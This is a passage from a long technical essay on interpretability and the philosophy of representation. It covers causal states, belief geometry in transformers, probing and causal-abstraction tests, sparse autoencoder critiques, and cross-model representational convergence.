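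Pizzochero and Ratti also measured how far each new image lay from its nearest training images in the network's internal activity, on a scale from 0 to 1. For images from the second hospital, the median distance to the ten nearest training images was 0.11 for correct answers and 0.19 for wrong ones. The median for correct answers was similarly low, at 0.17, when they tested ESM-2, a model that fills in missing parts of protein sequences, on proteins added to a database five years after the model's training data ended. They conclude that most successes of such models depend on patterns already in the training data.

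The measure makes that conclusion easier to reach, because images that the network classifies alike tend to produce similar activity in it, whatever they have in common. The comparison between hospitals is better evidence. It works as a practical version of Ladyman and Ross's projectibility, but someone has to choose which conditions to vary. Pizzochero and Ratti take no position on whether the shared patterns correspond to causes in the world.

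### Causal states

Jones and Brown can use different patterns because both tolerate avoidable errors. If a summary of the past has to support the best possible predictions, there is a unique smallest one. It comes from computational mechanics, a theory of prediction for sequences. Two pasts belong to the same *causal state* if they give the same probabilities to every possible future:

past₁ ~ past₂ exactly when P(future | past₁) = P(future | past₂)

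Suppose a doorbell's chime lasts two seconds, and a microphone records 1 for each second of sound and 0 for each second of silence. Whenever the bell is idle, it starts a chime in the next second with probability ½. Chimes can follow one another directly, so the record might read 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 1 0.

| End of the record | State of the bell | Probability of sound next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | idle | ½ |
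| 0 1 | midway through a chime | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | idle | ½ |
| 0 1 1 1 | midway through a chime | 1 |

Every past that contains a 0 falls into one of two causal states, depending on whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. No fixed number of recent symbols is always enough to identify the state, because they might all be 1s.

Using the causal state also shortens the record. The bell sounds two thirds of the time, so a code based on that frequency alone needs 0.92 bits per second. A code that tracks the state needs 1 bit for each second that starts with the bell idle and none for the others, an average of 0.67 bits per second. A 900-second recording therefore takes 600 bits instead of 826.

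The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* linked Dennett's patterns to minimal predictive models of this kind before anyone had proved that such a model was unique. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield published the theorem in 2001. It covers every summary R that someone can compute from the past and that predicts the whole future as well as the full past does:

1. If two pasts have the same value of R, they must give the same probabilities to every future, because R would otherwise lose predictive information.
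2. Those two pasts are therefore in the same causal state, so R determines the causal state.
3. The entropy of R is then at least that of the causal state. If the two are equal, each determines the other, and R is the causal state under different labels.

The doorbell's state carries 0.92 bits of information, and any summary that predicts equally well must carry at least that much. This result resembles the translation theorem because every ideal predictor must contain the causal state.

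The doorbell's state is also a natural latent between past and future, because it can also be inferred from the number of 1s before the next 0. But many causal states are not natural latents. Suppose a light flashes at random but never in two consecutive seconds. Anyone predicting it has to know whether it has just flashed. If the next second is dark, the future does not show whether the light had just flashed, so the state fails the redundancy condition. The causal state is therefore grounded for agents who predict the future from the past, but not for everyone who explains the connection between the two.

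### Belief states inside transformers

For someone who switches on the microphone at a random moment, the bell is idle with probability ⅔. After one second of sound, the bell is equally likely to have started a chime (⅔ × ½ = ⅓) or finished one (⅓ × 1 = ⅓), so the probability that it is now idle falls to ½. Another second of sound brings it back to ⅔, and the first second of silence raises it to 1.

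The general rule applies to any hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token at each step. If η is the list of probabilities for the hidden states, then after token *x* it becomes

η′ = η T⁽ˣ⁾ / (η T⁽ˣ⁾ **1**)

Each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability of moving from one state to another while emitting *x*. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, and dividing by that total makes the new probabilities sum to 1. The list η is a belief state. With two hidden states, every belief state is a point on a line segment, and with three, it is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state.

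Shai, Marzen and colleagues were the first to find this predicted geometry inside transformers, in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states and three tokens, whose belief states form a fractal in the triangle. They then fitted a linear map from the network's 64 activity values to the correct beliefs, and the map's outputs formed the same fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared for inputs left out of the fit. When they fitted the map to beliefs shuffled among the inputs, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle.

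A second process emitted two random bits and then a third bit that showed whether the first two differed. Some of its 36 belief states give the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). The network therefore kept information about tokens beyond the next one, though Shai and colleagues could recover it only by combining all the layers.

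This is strong evidence that the networks represented what optimal prediction requires. A linear representation of the beliefs was not inevitable, because someone else had built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without one. However, the experiment didn't test whether the networks used these representations, and the processes had at most five hidden states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later found that attention heads, which move information between tokens, carry out a restricted form of the updating rule (*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, 2025).

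### Larger and less artificial settings

The test requires knowing the correct beliefs, which nobody can calculate for ordinary text. Later studies have either used more complicated known processes or used large language models with a weaker comparison.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) combined five independent processes into a single stream of tokens. Tracking every combination of hidden states would take 242 dimensions, while tracking each process separately takes 10. The trained network used about 11. The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which made separate tracking less accurate. Networks still adopted the 10-dimensional form first, and if the noise was strong enough, they added dimensions later in training. A network may divide the world into independent parts even when the data don't quite support that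 division, so finding a concept in a network is weaker evidence for a corresponding feature of the world than the theory of optimal prediction suggests.

The clearest results with large pretrained models come from artificial prompts. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, gave the language model Llama-3.2 long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve. The model's activity encoded its estimates of the curve's mean and spread along smooth, curved paths. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions soon centred on the new value, but their spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to narrow again.

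In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) asked a language model after each sentence of a story how happy, sad or frightening the story was. Linear probes on the model's activity predicted its ratings well. Emotions that were close together in the ratings were also close together in the activity, with a correlation of 0.92. These ratings have no correct answers, so the study shows that the model is consistent, but not that the text supports its beliefs.

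In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for belief triangles without knowing in advance what they would be about, and found 13 candidate groups of features. In five of them, a text's position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, in at least one of two versions of the test. None of three random control groups passed. An experiment that altered the model's activity gave some support to only one of the five. Its corners seemed to stand for the first, second and third person, but it passed the prediction test only for texts near the corners, where a mixture of beliefs matters least. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

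Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created natural-looking text with a known hidden variable. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while the variable, which had eight states, nudged the model's activity in one of eight unrelated directions. The states formed a ring, and at each token the variable kept its state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to a neighbouring one. Because Jerpelea controlled this process, Jerpelea could calculate the correct beliefs about the variable's state.

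A new transformer with 110 million parameters, trained only on these documents, learned to track the variable. A linear read-out accounted for 49% of the variation in the correct beliefs and identified the current state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer. Much of this came from recognising the eight directions, since a network trained on text whose variable jumped to any state at random accounted for 41% of the variation and identified the state 52% of the time. But only the first network arranged the states in a ring, and the true order fitted its activity better than any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The ring accounted for 38% of the variation among the states' average positions. Jerpelea did not test whether the network used the ring.

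### Choosing a language for descriptions

How much a data set can be compressed depends on the language used to describe it. The lengths of its shortest descriptions in two programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between the languages. This difference hardly matters for a very large data set, but for Dennett's 900 dots it could exceed the entire reduction in length from compression. The choice of language matters even more for single concepts, because any concept has a short description in a language with a short word for it, as Goodman's "grue" showed.

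No general method can find the length of the shortest description either. If a program could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one that has no description shorter than a million bits. But this second program would itself be a description of that string, and far shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. Finding a compression therefore proves that a pattern exists, but failing to find one doesn't rule a pattern out. The noise in Dennett's frame F, for example, came from a computer's "random" number generator, which is a short fixed procedure. If that procedure and its starting value take up few enough bits, frame F has a real pattern even though nobody could see it.

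Defining causal states doesn't require choosing a programming language, but the states still depend on what someone measures. Suppose the front and back doors have chimes of different pitch. If the recorder registers pitch, "midway through the front chime" and "midway through the back chime" are separate causal states, so the process has three states instead of two.

### More than one kind of minimal model

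The theorem about causal states covers only summaries that someone can compute from the past. A mechanism that generates the same data can be much smaller. Suppose a lamp contains a hidden latch. While the latch is open, the lamp stays lit, and each second the latch has a ½ chance of closing. While the latch is closed, each second there is a ½ chance that the lamp flickers off and the latch reopens.

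| Lit seconds since the last flicker | Probability that the latch is closed | Probability of a flicker next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | ½ | ¼ |
| 2 | ⅔ | ⅓ |
| 3 | ¾ | ⅜ |

The probability of a flicker keeps rising, so each row is a separate causal state and there are infinitely many. The causal states carry 2.7 bits on average, while the latch has two positions and carries 1 bit. An engineer would call the latch the real hidden variable, but an ideal predictor has to track the time since the last flicker and can determine the latch's position with certainty only just after a flicker.

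Belief states partly reconcile the two descriptions. Every causal state of the lamp is a point on one line segment, whose ends stand for an open and a closed latch. A network could therefore represent any of them with one number. Shai and colleagues suggest that the number of dimensions a network needs depends on the size of the smallest generator, not on the number of causal states.

But the smallest model that generates a sequence need not be an ordinary hidden Markov model. Some sequences that would require infinitely many hidden states in such a model can be generated with a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory. Others cannot be generated by any finite quantum system, but need only a few dimensions in theories more general than quantum mechanics. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks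 on both kinds of sequence. In transformers and in an older type of network, a linear map from the network's activity recovered the geometry of the smaller model's states, and fitted it better than the geometry of a finite classical approximation. The networks ran on ordinary computers, and the sequences need not have come from a quantum device, because lists of real numbers can follow the same algebra.

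"Minimal" can therefore mean having the fewest causal states, hidden states or dimensions, and these criteria can give different latents for the same data. Shai and colleagues note that infinitely many hidden Markov models generate any given sequence of this kind. The data determine which predictions each past supports, and so the arrangement of the belief points up to a linear change of coordinates, but not which hidden states to put at the corners.

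## Testing whether a network's internal features carry a concept

Natural latents, condensation and the other criteria apply to variables in a model of the data. Before applying them to a trained network, researchers have to show that a pattern in its activity carries the value of a concept.

### Six levels of claim

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, grades claims of this kind on six levels. The table applies these levels to the concept "this text is in French".

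| Level | Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The activity contains information about whether the text is in French | Some decoder guesses better from the activity than a stated predictor does without it |
| 2 | The information is accessible | A decoder of a stated kind, such as a weighted sum, reaches a stated accuracy |
| 3 | A particular direction in the activity is the one for French | A method recovers that direction from samples of activity, up to order, sign and scale |
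| 4 | A set of extracted features can stand in for the activity | The network behaves the same when a reconstruction from the features replaces the activity |
| 5 | The network uses the feature | Changing the feature changes the network's behaviour by the claimed route |
| 6 | The account of how the network uses the feature is correct | The account predicts results it was not fitted to |

Evidence for one level doesn't always establish the levels below or above it. For example, a probe may read a concept accurately even when several sets of directions explain the activity equally well, and a reconstruction may preserve the network's behaviour without reproducing its computation. All six levels concern a single network, so evidence for them can't show that the concept is grounded in the world.

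### Probes and control tasks

A successful probe is evidence for the first two levels, but the result depends on the kind of probe. Suppose a neuron has the value 1 when a text only mentions a dog, −1 when it is only in French, and 0 when both or neither are true. Each concept applies to 5% of texts, independently of the other. A decoder that reads positive values as "mentions a dog" and negative values as "in French" is wrong only when both concepts are present, and it explains about 95% of the variation in each. The best linear probe explains only half, however rare the concepts are. A low score from a linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a concept is absent.

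A powerful probe can learn to work out the answer itself, so its success may not show that the network encodes the concept. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. If the real task is to label words by part of speech, the control task is to predict a label assigned at random to each word in the vocabulary. Random labels have no relation to what the network has learned, so the probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang looked for probes that did well on the real task and badly on the control. A probe that scored 97% on parts of speech and 95% on random labels would provide little evidence that the network encodes parts of speech.

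A probe that passes this check still shows only that the information is present. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, as *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) points out, but nothing in the tree has the function of representing its age.

### Harding's conditions: information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science into experiments. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the network uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

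A probe tests the first condition. To test the second, Harding would edit the activity so that probes predict the property less confidently, while leaving the predictions of probes for other properties unchanged. The network's output should then get worse in the way the hypothesis predicts. Suppose a network continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1% of the time. If its activity represents the subject as singular, erasing that information should bring the probability of each word to about 50%. If the network switched to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1% of the time, its output might be worse, but this would not be evidence that it had represented the subject as singular.

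To test whether a network misrepresents something, a researcher can correct its internal activity and see whether its output improves. Suppose a network classifies the grammatical sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activity until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, leaving other properties unchanged. If the network becomes more likely to accept the sentence, the original activity misrepresented the word.

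Measuring information can't identify errors of this kind. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of people wearing prisms over their eyes, who may at first reach to the left for an object on their right. Their internal states carry as much information about what they see as those of people without prisms, so the amount of information gives no reason to call one of these states mistaken.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) disputes the condition about error. It argues that representation and misrepresentation alone don't explain a system's successes and failures, so a list of signs of representation need not include the possibility of error. It also objects to Harding's definition of representation as relative to a task. The error condition is still useful for identifying a concept. If some activity occurs in response to dogs and also to horses in poor light, we can call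 it a concept of dogs only if we can say why the response to horses is a mistake.

Nobody can meet Harding's conditions exactly, because an experimenter would have to consider every way the later layers might use the activity and leave every other property unchanged. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal and suggests training several probes for each property and controlling for many others. The choice of probes still matters, and Harding suggests restricting them to linear probes that are no larger than necessary.

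### Matching a network to an algorithm

Interventions can also test a hypothesis about how a network solves a whole task. The hypothesis is an algorithm with named inner variables. If corresponding changes to the algorithm and the network have the same effects, the algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network.

One test uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm for this task stores whether the giver was named first or second in one variable, then outputs the other name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on this sentence and on another in which the giver is named first. They then copy the activations thought to record the giver's position from the second run into the first. The same swap in the algorithm changes its answer to "Kristi", so the network's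 answer should change to "Kristi" too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

Researchers usually don't expect to find the variable in a particular set of neurons, so they train an alignment map, an invertible function that gives the activity new coordinates. They then swap some of these coordinates and convert the result back into activity. Most researchers use maps that only rotate the activity, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map.

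Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the maps, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs produce different activity in every layer.
- Every output can be produced from some activity in every layer.
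- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm, with at least one to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof constructs a suitable map. A simplified version for one layer with two coordinates goes as follows.

1. Let the sentence about the mango be input 17, and let input 42 be a sentence in which the first person named is the giver. The map gives the activity for input 17 the coordinates (17, 17) and the activity for input 42 the coordinates (42, 42). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input.
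2. The first coordinate stands for the giver's position, which anyone can look up from the number of the input.
3. Copying the first coordinate from input 42 into input 17 gives (42, 17). No input produces this pair, but it shows that the position comes from input 42 and the names come from input 17. The algorithm's answer is therefore "Kristi".
4. The map has to convert (42, 17) back into some activity, and we are free to choose which. We pick activity that no input produces and that makes the later layers output "Kristi".
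5. We do the same for every other pair. Infinitely many activity vectors lead to each answer, so no two pairs need to share one.

Causal abstraction becomes a trivial test if any map between the network and the algorithm is allowed, because the map can have the algorithm's answers built into it. A perfect match is then no evidence of how the network normally solves the task. Newman's objection to structural realism has the same form, because we learn very little from the claim that some suitable relation exists if any relation is allowed.

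The construction needs perfect knowledge of the network, so it might not have mattered in practice. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained flexible alignment maps on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. On sentences like the one about the mango, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100% even for networks with random weights, which can't do the task. The largest model began to learn the task about 3,000 steps into training, but the most flexible map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps limited to rotating the activity came close to a perfect match only once the model was fully trained.

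The theorem does not apply if the maps are limited to rotations, but this restriction assumes that networks encode concepts linearly, which is one of the things researchers hoped to find out. Sutter and colleagues recommend the restriction only when there is independent reason to believe that assumption. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and the earlier debate about probes never settled how to do that.

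A better safeguard is to test the map on unfamiliar material. The flexible maps worked on new sentences, but their accuracy was low when the sentences used names that had not appeared in training. A map that had found how the network records the giver's position should have worked for any names. This check is close to level 6 because it tests the account on results it was not fitted to. Researchers must still choose a type of map, but the check can expose a match that depends on memorised names.

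### Interpretable features in random networks

Sparse autoencoders find features without needing a hypothesis in advance, so researchers need another way to judge those features. In one common automated method, a language model describes a feature after seeing texts that activate it, then uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with versions that had random weights, and scored 100 features from each autoencoder. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a control where each token received a new random vector every time it occurred, the scores were close to chance.

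Even a random network gives the same token a consistent starting vector, which may be why an autoencoder can find a feature for "Tuesday" in a network that has learned nothing about days. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as expected if the features became more abstract. In the random models, most features continued to respond to only one or a few tokens. An interpretable feature may therefore correspond to something real in the text, such as a particular word, without being a concept the network formed.

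The result doesn't show that the features of trained networks are meaningless, and Heap and colleagues don't claim that it does. The average score is an unreliable sign of learning, but comparing a trained network with a random one can still be informative. The gap between the two was wider in Heap and colleagues' smaller models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic found that the scores separated trained one-layer networks from random ones. A 2024 study of networks trained on chess games also found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones.

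In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether autoencoders recover the right directions, the level 3 claim. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each of four autoencoder designs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity. When all the directions were equally common, three designs explained about 67% of the variation but recovered almost none of the directions (one found only 3 of the 3,200). The fourth recovered 99.9%. When some directions were much rarer than others, as in real networks, all four designs explained about 71% of the variation. The best design then recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

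Nobody knows the correct directions for real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some parts at random values or kept the directions close to random starting points.

| Test | Ordinary autoencoder | Constrained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activity explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
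| Accuracy of detecting a named concept with one feature | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Score for targeted edits | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row is the most surprising because it involves interventions. A successful edit changes a model's answer about which country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer about the language spoken there as French. Researchers have to train a mask to choose which of tens of thousands of features to change, so some of the success may come from fitting the mask, as with alignment maps.

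The closest competitor was only partly random. Training could turn each of its directions by up to 37 degrees, enough to learn a good deal, and could also change the part of the autoencoder that determines when a feature is active. When the directions stayed fixed, the share of variation explained fell to 0.58 and the score for edits to about 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

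### No canonical set of features

Even a perfect reconstruction might not reveal a unique set of concepts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Patrick Leask and others compared autoencoders of different sizes trained on the same network. The smaller ones were incomplete, because some features of the larger ones captured information they had missed. Other features of the larger ones could be broken down into more general features, such as a feature for Einstein that split into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

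A small example shows how training can favour compound features. Suppose a network is given images of red or blue squares and circles, and its activity is the sum of a direction for the colour and a direction for the shape. These directions all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.

| Dictionary | Features active per picture | Total activation per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Red, blue, square, circle | 2 | 2 |
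| Red square, red circle, blue square, blue circle | 1 | 1.41 |

Each dictionary has four features and rebuilds the activity perfectly. Training favours the compound features whether it penalises the number of active features or their total activation. With ten colours and ten shapes, the simple dictionary would need 20 features and the compound one 100. A large autoencoder would have room for the compound features, but one with only 20 features would not.

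One response is to change the training. The Matryoshka autoencoder nests small dictionaries inside larger ones to preserve general features, but it was among the designs that recovered only 7–9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' harder test. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for other methods or accepting that no single dictionary size is correct and choosing one to suit the task. Condensation instead scores features by what they are about as well as by how few are active.

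The lack of canonical units is a smaller problem for testing whether a concept is grounded than for finding grounded concepts by reading a list of features. Whether the observations determine a picture's colour doesn't depend on how an autoencoder divides up the network's activity. The compound dictionary can still represent "red" as the sum of "red square" and "red circle", although a researcher who tested only the listed features would miss "red".

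### What a feature is about

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that none of this evidence is enough if it shows only that a network's activity has the same structure as something else. They mainly dispute the claim that similar patterns of activity in different models reveal the structure of reality. They argue that such similarity doesn't determine what any state is about.

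These tests draw on a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised in the 1980s. Suppose dogs usually cause a certain brain state, but a horse in poor light sometimes causes it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", and the response to the horse isn't a mistake. The dog, the light it reflects and the image on the retina are also all part of the causal chain, and correlation alone doesn't show which of them the state represents. Even if two brains had exactly the same pattern of responses, that wouldn't settle either question.

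One influential answer is that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. If the state exists because it helped animals deal with dogs, then it represents dogs, and the response to the horse is an error. In the usual version, this function comes from evolution. Donald Davidson's Swampman example raises a problem for that version. Lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact copy of a person. The copy's brain works normally but has no evolutionary history, so on the evolutionary account none of its states would represent anything.

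The philosopher Nicholas Shea replies that the copy's states would gradually come to represent things as it learned from its successes and failures. Landau and Keren favour this version because it also allows the states of a trained network to represent things. On this view, researchers have to find out which later parts of the network use a state and how the state contributes to success at a task. Interventions and studies of the network's mechanisms are therefore more relevant than comparisons of structure.

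Function accounts for error better than correlation does, but it doesn't settle whether a concept is grounded. For example, suppose a network sees the first of two tosses of one of the bent coins and predicts the second. Its only internal state is "up" after heads and "down" after tails, and when it is "up", the network gives heads a probability of 0.82. This state could be about the first toss or about which coin is in use.

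If the box contains Alice's two bent coins, there is a good case that the state is about the coin. The network succeeds because heads on the first toss usually means that the coin favours heads. When the coin that favours tails lands heads first, changing the state to "down" reduces the network's average loss on the second toss from 2.26 bits to 0.51. This resembles Harding's test for error and suggests that the state had misrepresented the coin. The test isn't clean, because the edit also changes the information about the first toss.

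Suppose the box instead contains a machine built to Bob's model, in which the second toss usually copies the first. The same network does equally well at the same task, but its state must now represent the first toss, because there are no bent coins. Judged by function, the state represents different things in the two boxes, although the network and the statistics of its data are identical. Landau and Keren can accept this, because they ask what determines content, and that can depend on the world outside the network. But we need to know what is in the box before we can use function to work out what the state represents.

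The two-camera example shows that neither function nor groundedness implies the other. Suppose someone trains a network on both pictures to report only whether there is a moth on the first lens. The network uses information about the moth, and interventions could confirm this, although the moth is an optional concept for these observations. The lamp is grounded, and a probe might read it from the network's activity, but it has no function in this network, so erasing the information about it would leave the reports about the moth unchanged.

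## Agreement between independently trained models as evidence

A concept that appears in one network may be an accident of that network's training. If the same concept appears in many networks that different groups trained separately, an accident is less likely, and the concept probably has a common cause. The argument from agreement takes this cause to be the world. Similarly, the agreement between physicists' different methods of measuring Avogadro's number was evidence for atoms.

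The translation theorem for natural latents gives a reason to expect models to agree about grounded concepts. Inferring that concepts are grounded because models agree about them reverses this reasoning, so it requires ruling out other causes of the agreement. Trained networks usually have a great deal in common, whereas the physicists' methods shared little except the atoms.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce agreement | What would count against it |
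|---|---|---|
| Shared data | All the networks learn the same artefact, such as one hospital's way of staining slides | Agreement between networks whose data come from unrelated sources |
| Shared architecture | One design makes certain patterns easy to learn | Agreement across very different designs |
| Shared objective | One training task rewards the same distinctions every time | Agreement across very different tasks |
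| Flawed measure | The similarity score is high even for unrelated networks | A score well above the one for mismatched data |

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known version of the argument concerns whole representations instead of single concepts. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different objectives, data and modalities (kinds of input, such as images or text) are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of things on a wall. Training data correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that larger and more capable networks recover more of the reality behind the data.

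A vision network and a language model have no neurons in common, so Huh and colleagues compared which items each network treats as similar:

1. Take 1,024 images from Wikipedia, each with its caption.
2. Run the images through the vision network and the captions through the language model, and record the activity for each item.
3. For each image, find the ten other images with the most similar activity. For its caption, find the ten most similar captions.
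4. Count how many of the ten neighbours are the same items in both lists, and divide by ten.
5. Average the result over all the items. Repeat this for every pairing of a layer in one network with a layer in the other, and keep the highest score.

This score, called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, is 1 if every input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks and about 0.01 if the neighbours match only by chance. Rotating a network's activity doesn't change the score.

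Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better also overlapped more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that solved more visual tasks resembled one another more closely. But the highest overlap between language and vision was only 0.16, and the researchers left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why models converge on similar representations: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. The last reason partly supports rival explanations of convergence, because the preference for simplicity is a property of the networks rather than the world.

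They also prove convergence for an idealised world made up of separate events, each with exactly one image and one caption. The learners train by distinguishing observations that occur close together from random pairs. The best possible learner gives two observations *a* and *b* a similarity of

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

plus a constant, which measures how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. If kettles and cups occur together 50 times as often as chance predicts, the ratio is 50 in the images and also in the captions. Both learners therefore end up with the same similarities.

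Real images and captions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The proof also assumes that both kinds of data sample events in the same way. If people like to photograph kettles beside cups and to write about them together, both learners will overestimate how often the two occur together, but they will still agree. Huh and colleagues even allow an "event" to be just an index that links observations. The proof therefore supports what Landau and Keren call the more modest reading, that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

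Huh and colleagues learned similarities between colours from how often the colours appeared near each other in images, and compared them with similarities from language models. Both roughly matched human perception. Shared pixels can't explain this, because the language models weren't trained on any. But people who see colours wrote the text, so human vision and the colours themselves are both possible common causes.

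### Correcting for chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger networks can appear more similar by chance. The first affects measures such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between every pair of items in one network with those in the other and scores the match from 0 to 1. If we assign each of 1,024 items two unrelated random vectors, the CKA between the two sets is about 0.11 when each vector contains 128 numbers and about 0.5 when each contains 1,024. Networks with more neurons per layer can therefore score higher without being more similar.

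The second problem comes from keeping only the best pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs to choose from, and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks are more likely to have a pair that matches by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by measuring how similar the networks look when the items don't correspond:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images.
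2. Compute the score for every pair of layers, with the same shuffle throughout, and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this many times and find the threshold *t* that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. If the real score *s* is below *t*, set it to zero. Otherwise, replace it with (*s* − *t*)/(1 − *t*).

With a threshold of 0.5, the correction lowers a CKA of 0.6 to 0.2 and leaves a perfect score at 1. It was applied to 204 pairs of vision and language networks to measure how strongly each score still correlated with the language model's ability.

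| Measure | What has to match | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | Similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Positions of all items, after the best rotation | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which items are closest | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The trend in overall similarity largely disappeared, but the trend in shared neighbours remained. The networks matched on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues call this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, since networks that matched on all distances would also match on neighbours.

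### How detailed the agreement is

Even the agreement about neighbours may be coarse. If a collection contains only two pictures of cars, any competent network will place them close together. In a collection with thousands of cars, a picture's nearest neighbour in a vision network may be another car in the same pose, while in a language model it is a caption about the same make of car. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested this by enlarging the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. The overlap between the neighbours in a vision network and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. It stayed stable only when the nearest 1% of items counted as neighbours, which is 150,000 items in the largest collection.

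A larger collection makes the test stricter for any two networks, because the ten nearest items are closer together. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. In a separate test, six language models agreed closely about which captions were most alike within a single category of object, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The fine detail in these networks is therefore not noise, but the version that language models share differs from the one that vision networks share. Longer captions closed only part of this gap. Agreement among language models alone could not have shown whether a detail comes from the objects or from the way people describe them.

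Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data would be enough to explain the coarse agreement. They also checked the original trend on 55 language models. For recent models, overlap with vision models levelled off as scores on reasoning and knowledge tests rose, although it partly kept rising with scores on text prediction and common sense.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, measured how quickly overlap falls for different pairs of networks. Their results imply that when the collection grows tenfold, overlap typically falls by about 73% for a vision network and a language model, 38% for two vision networks, and 2% for two copies of one language model with different random starting points. Agreement is thus most robust between networks that share the most. All the rival explanations based on shared training predict this order, but so does the Platonic hypothesis,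 because images and captions contain different information.

### Disputes about the measure

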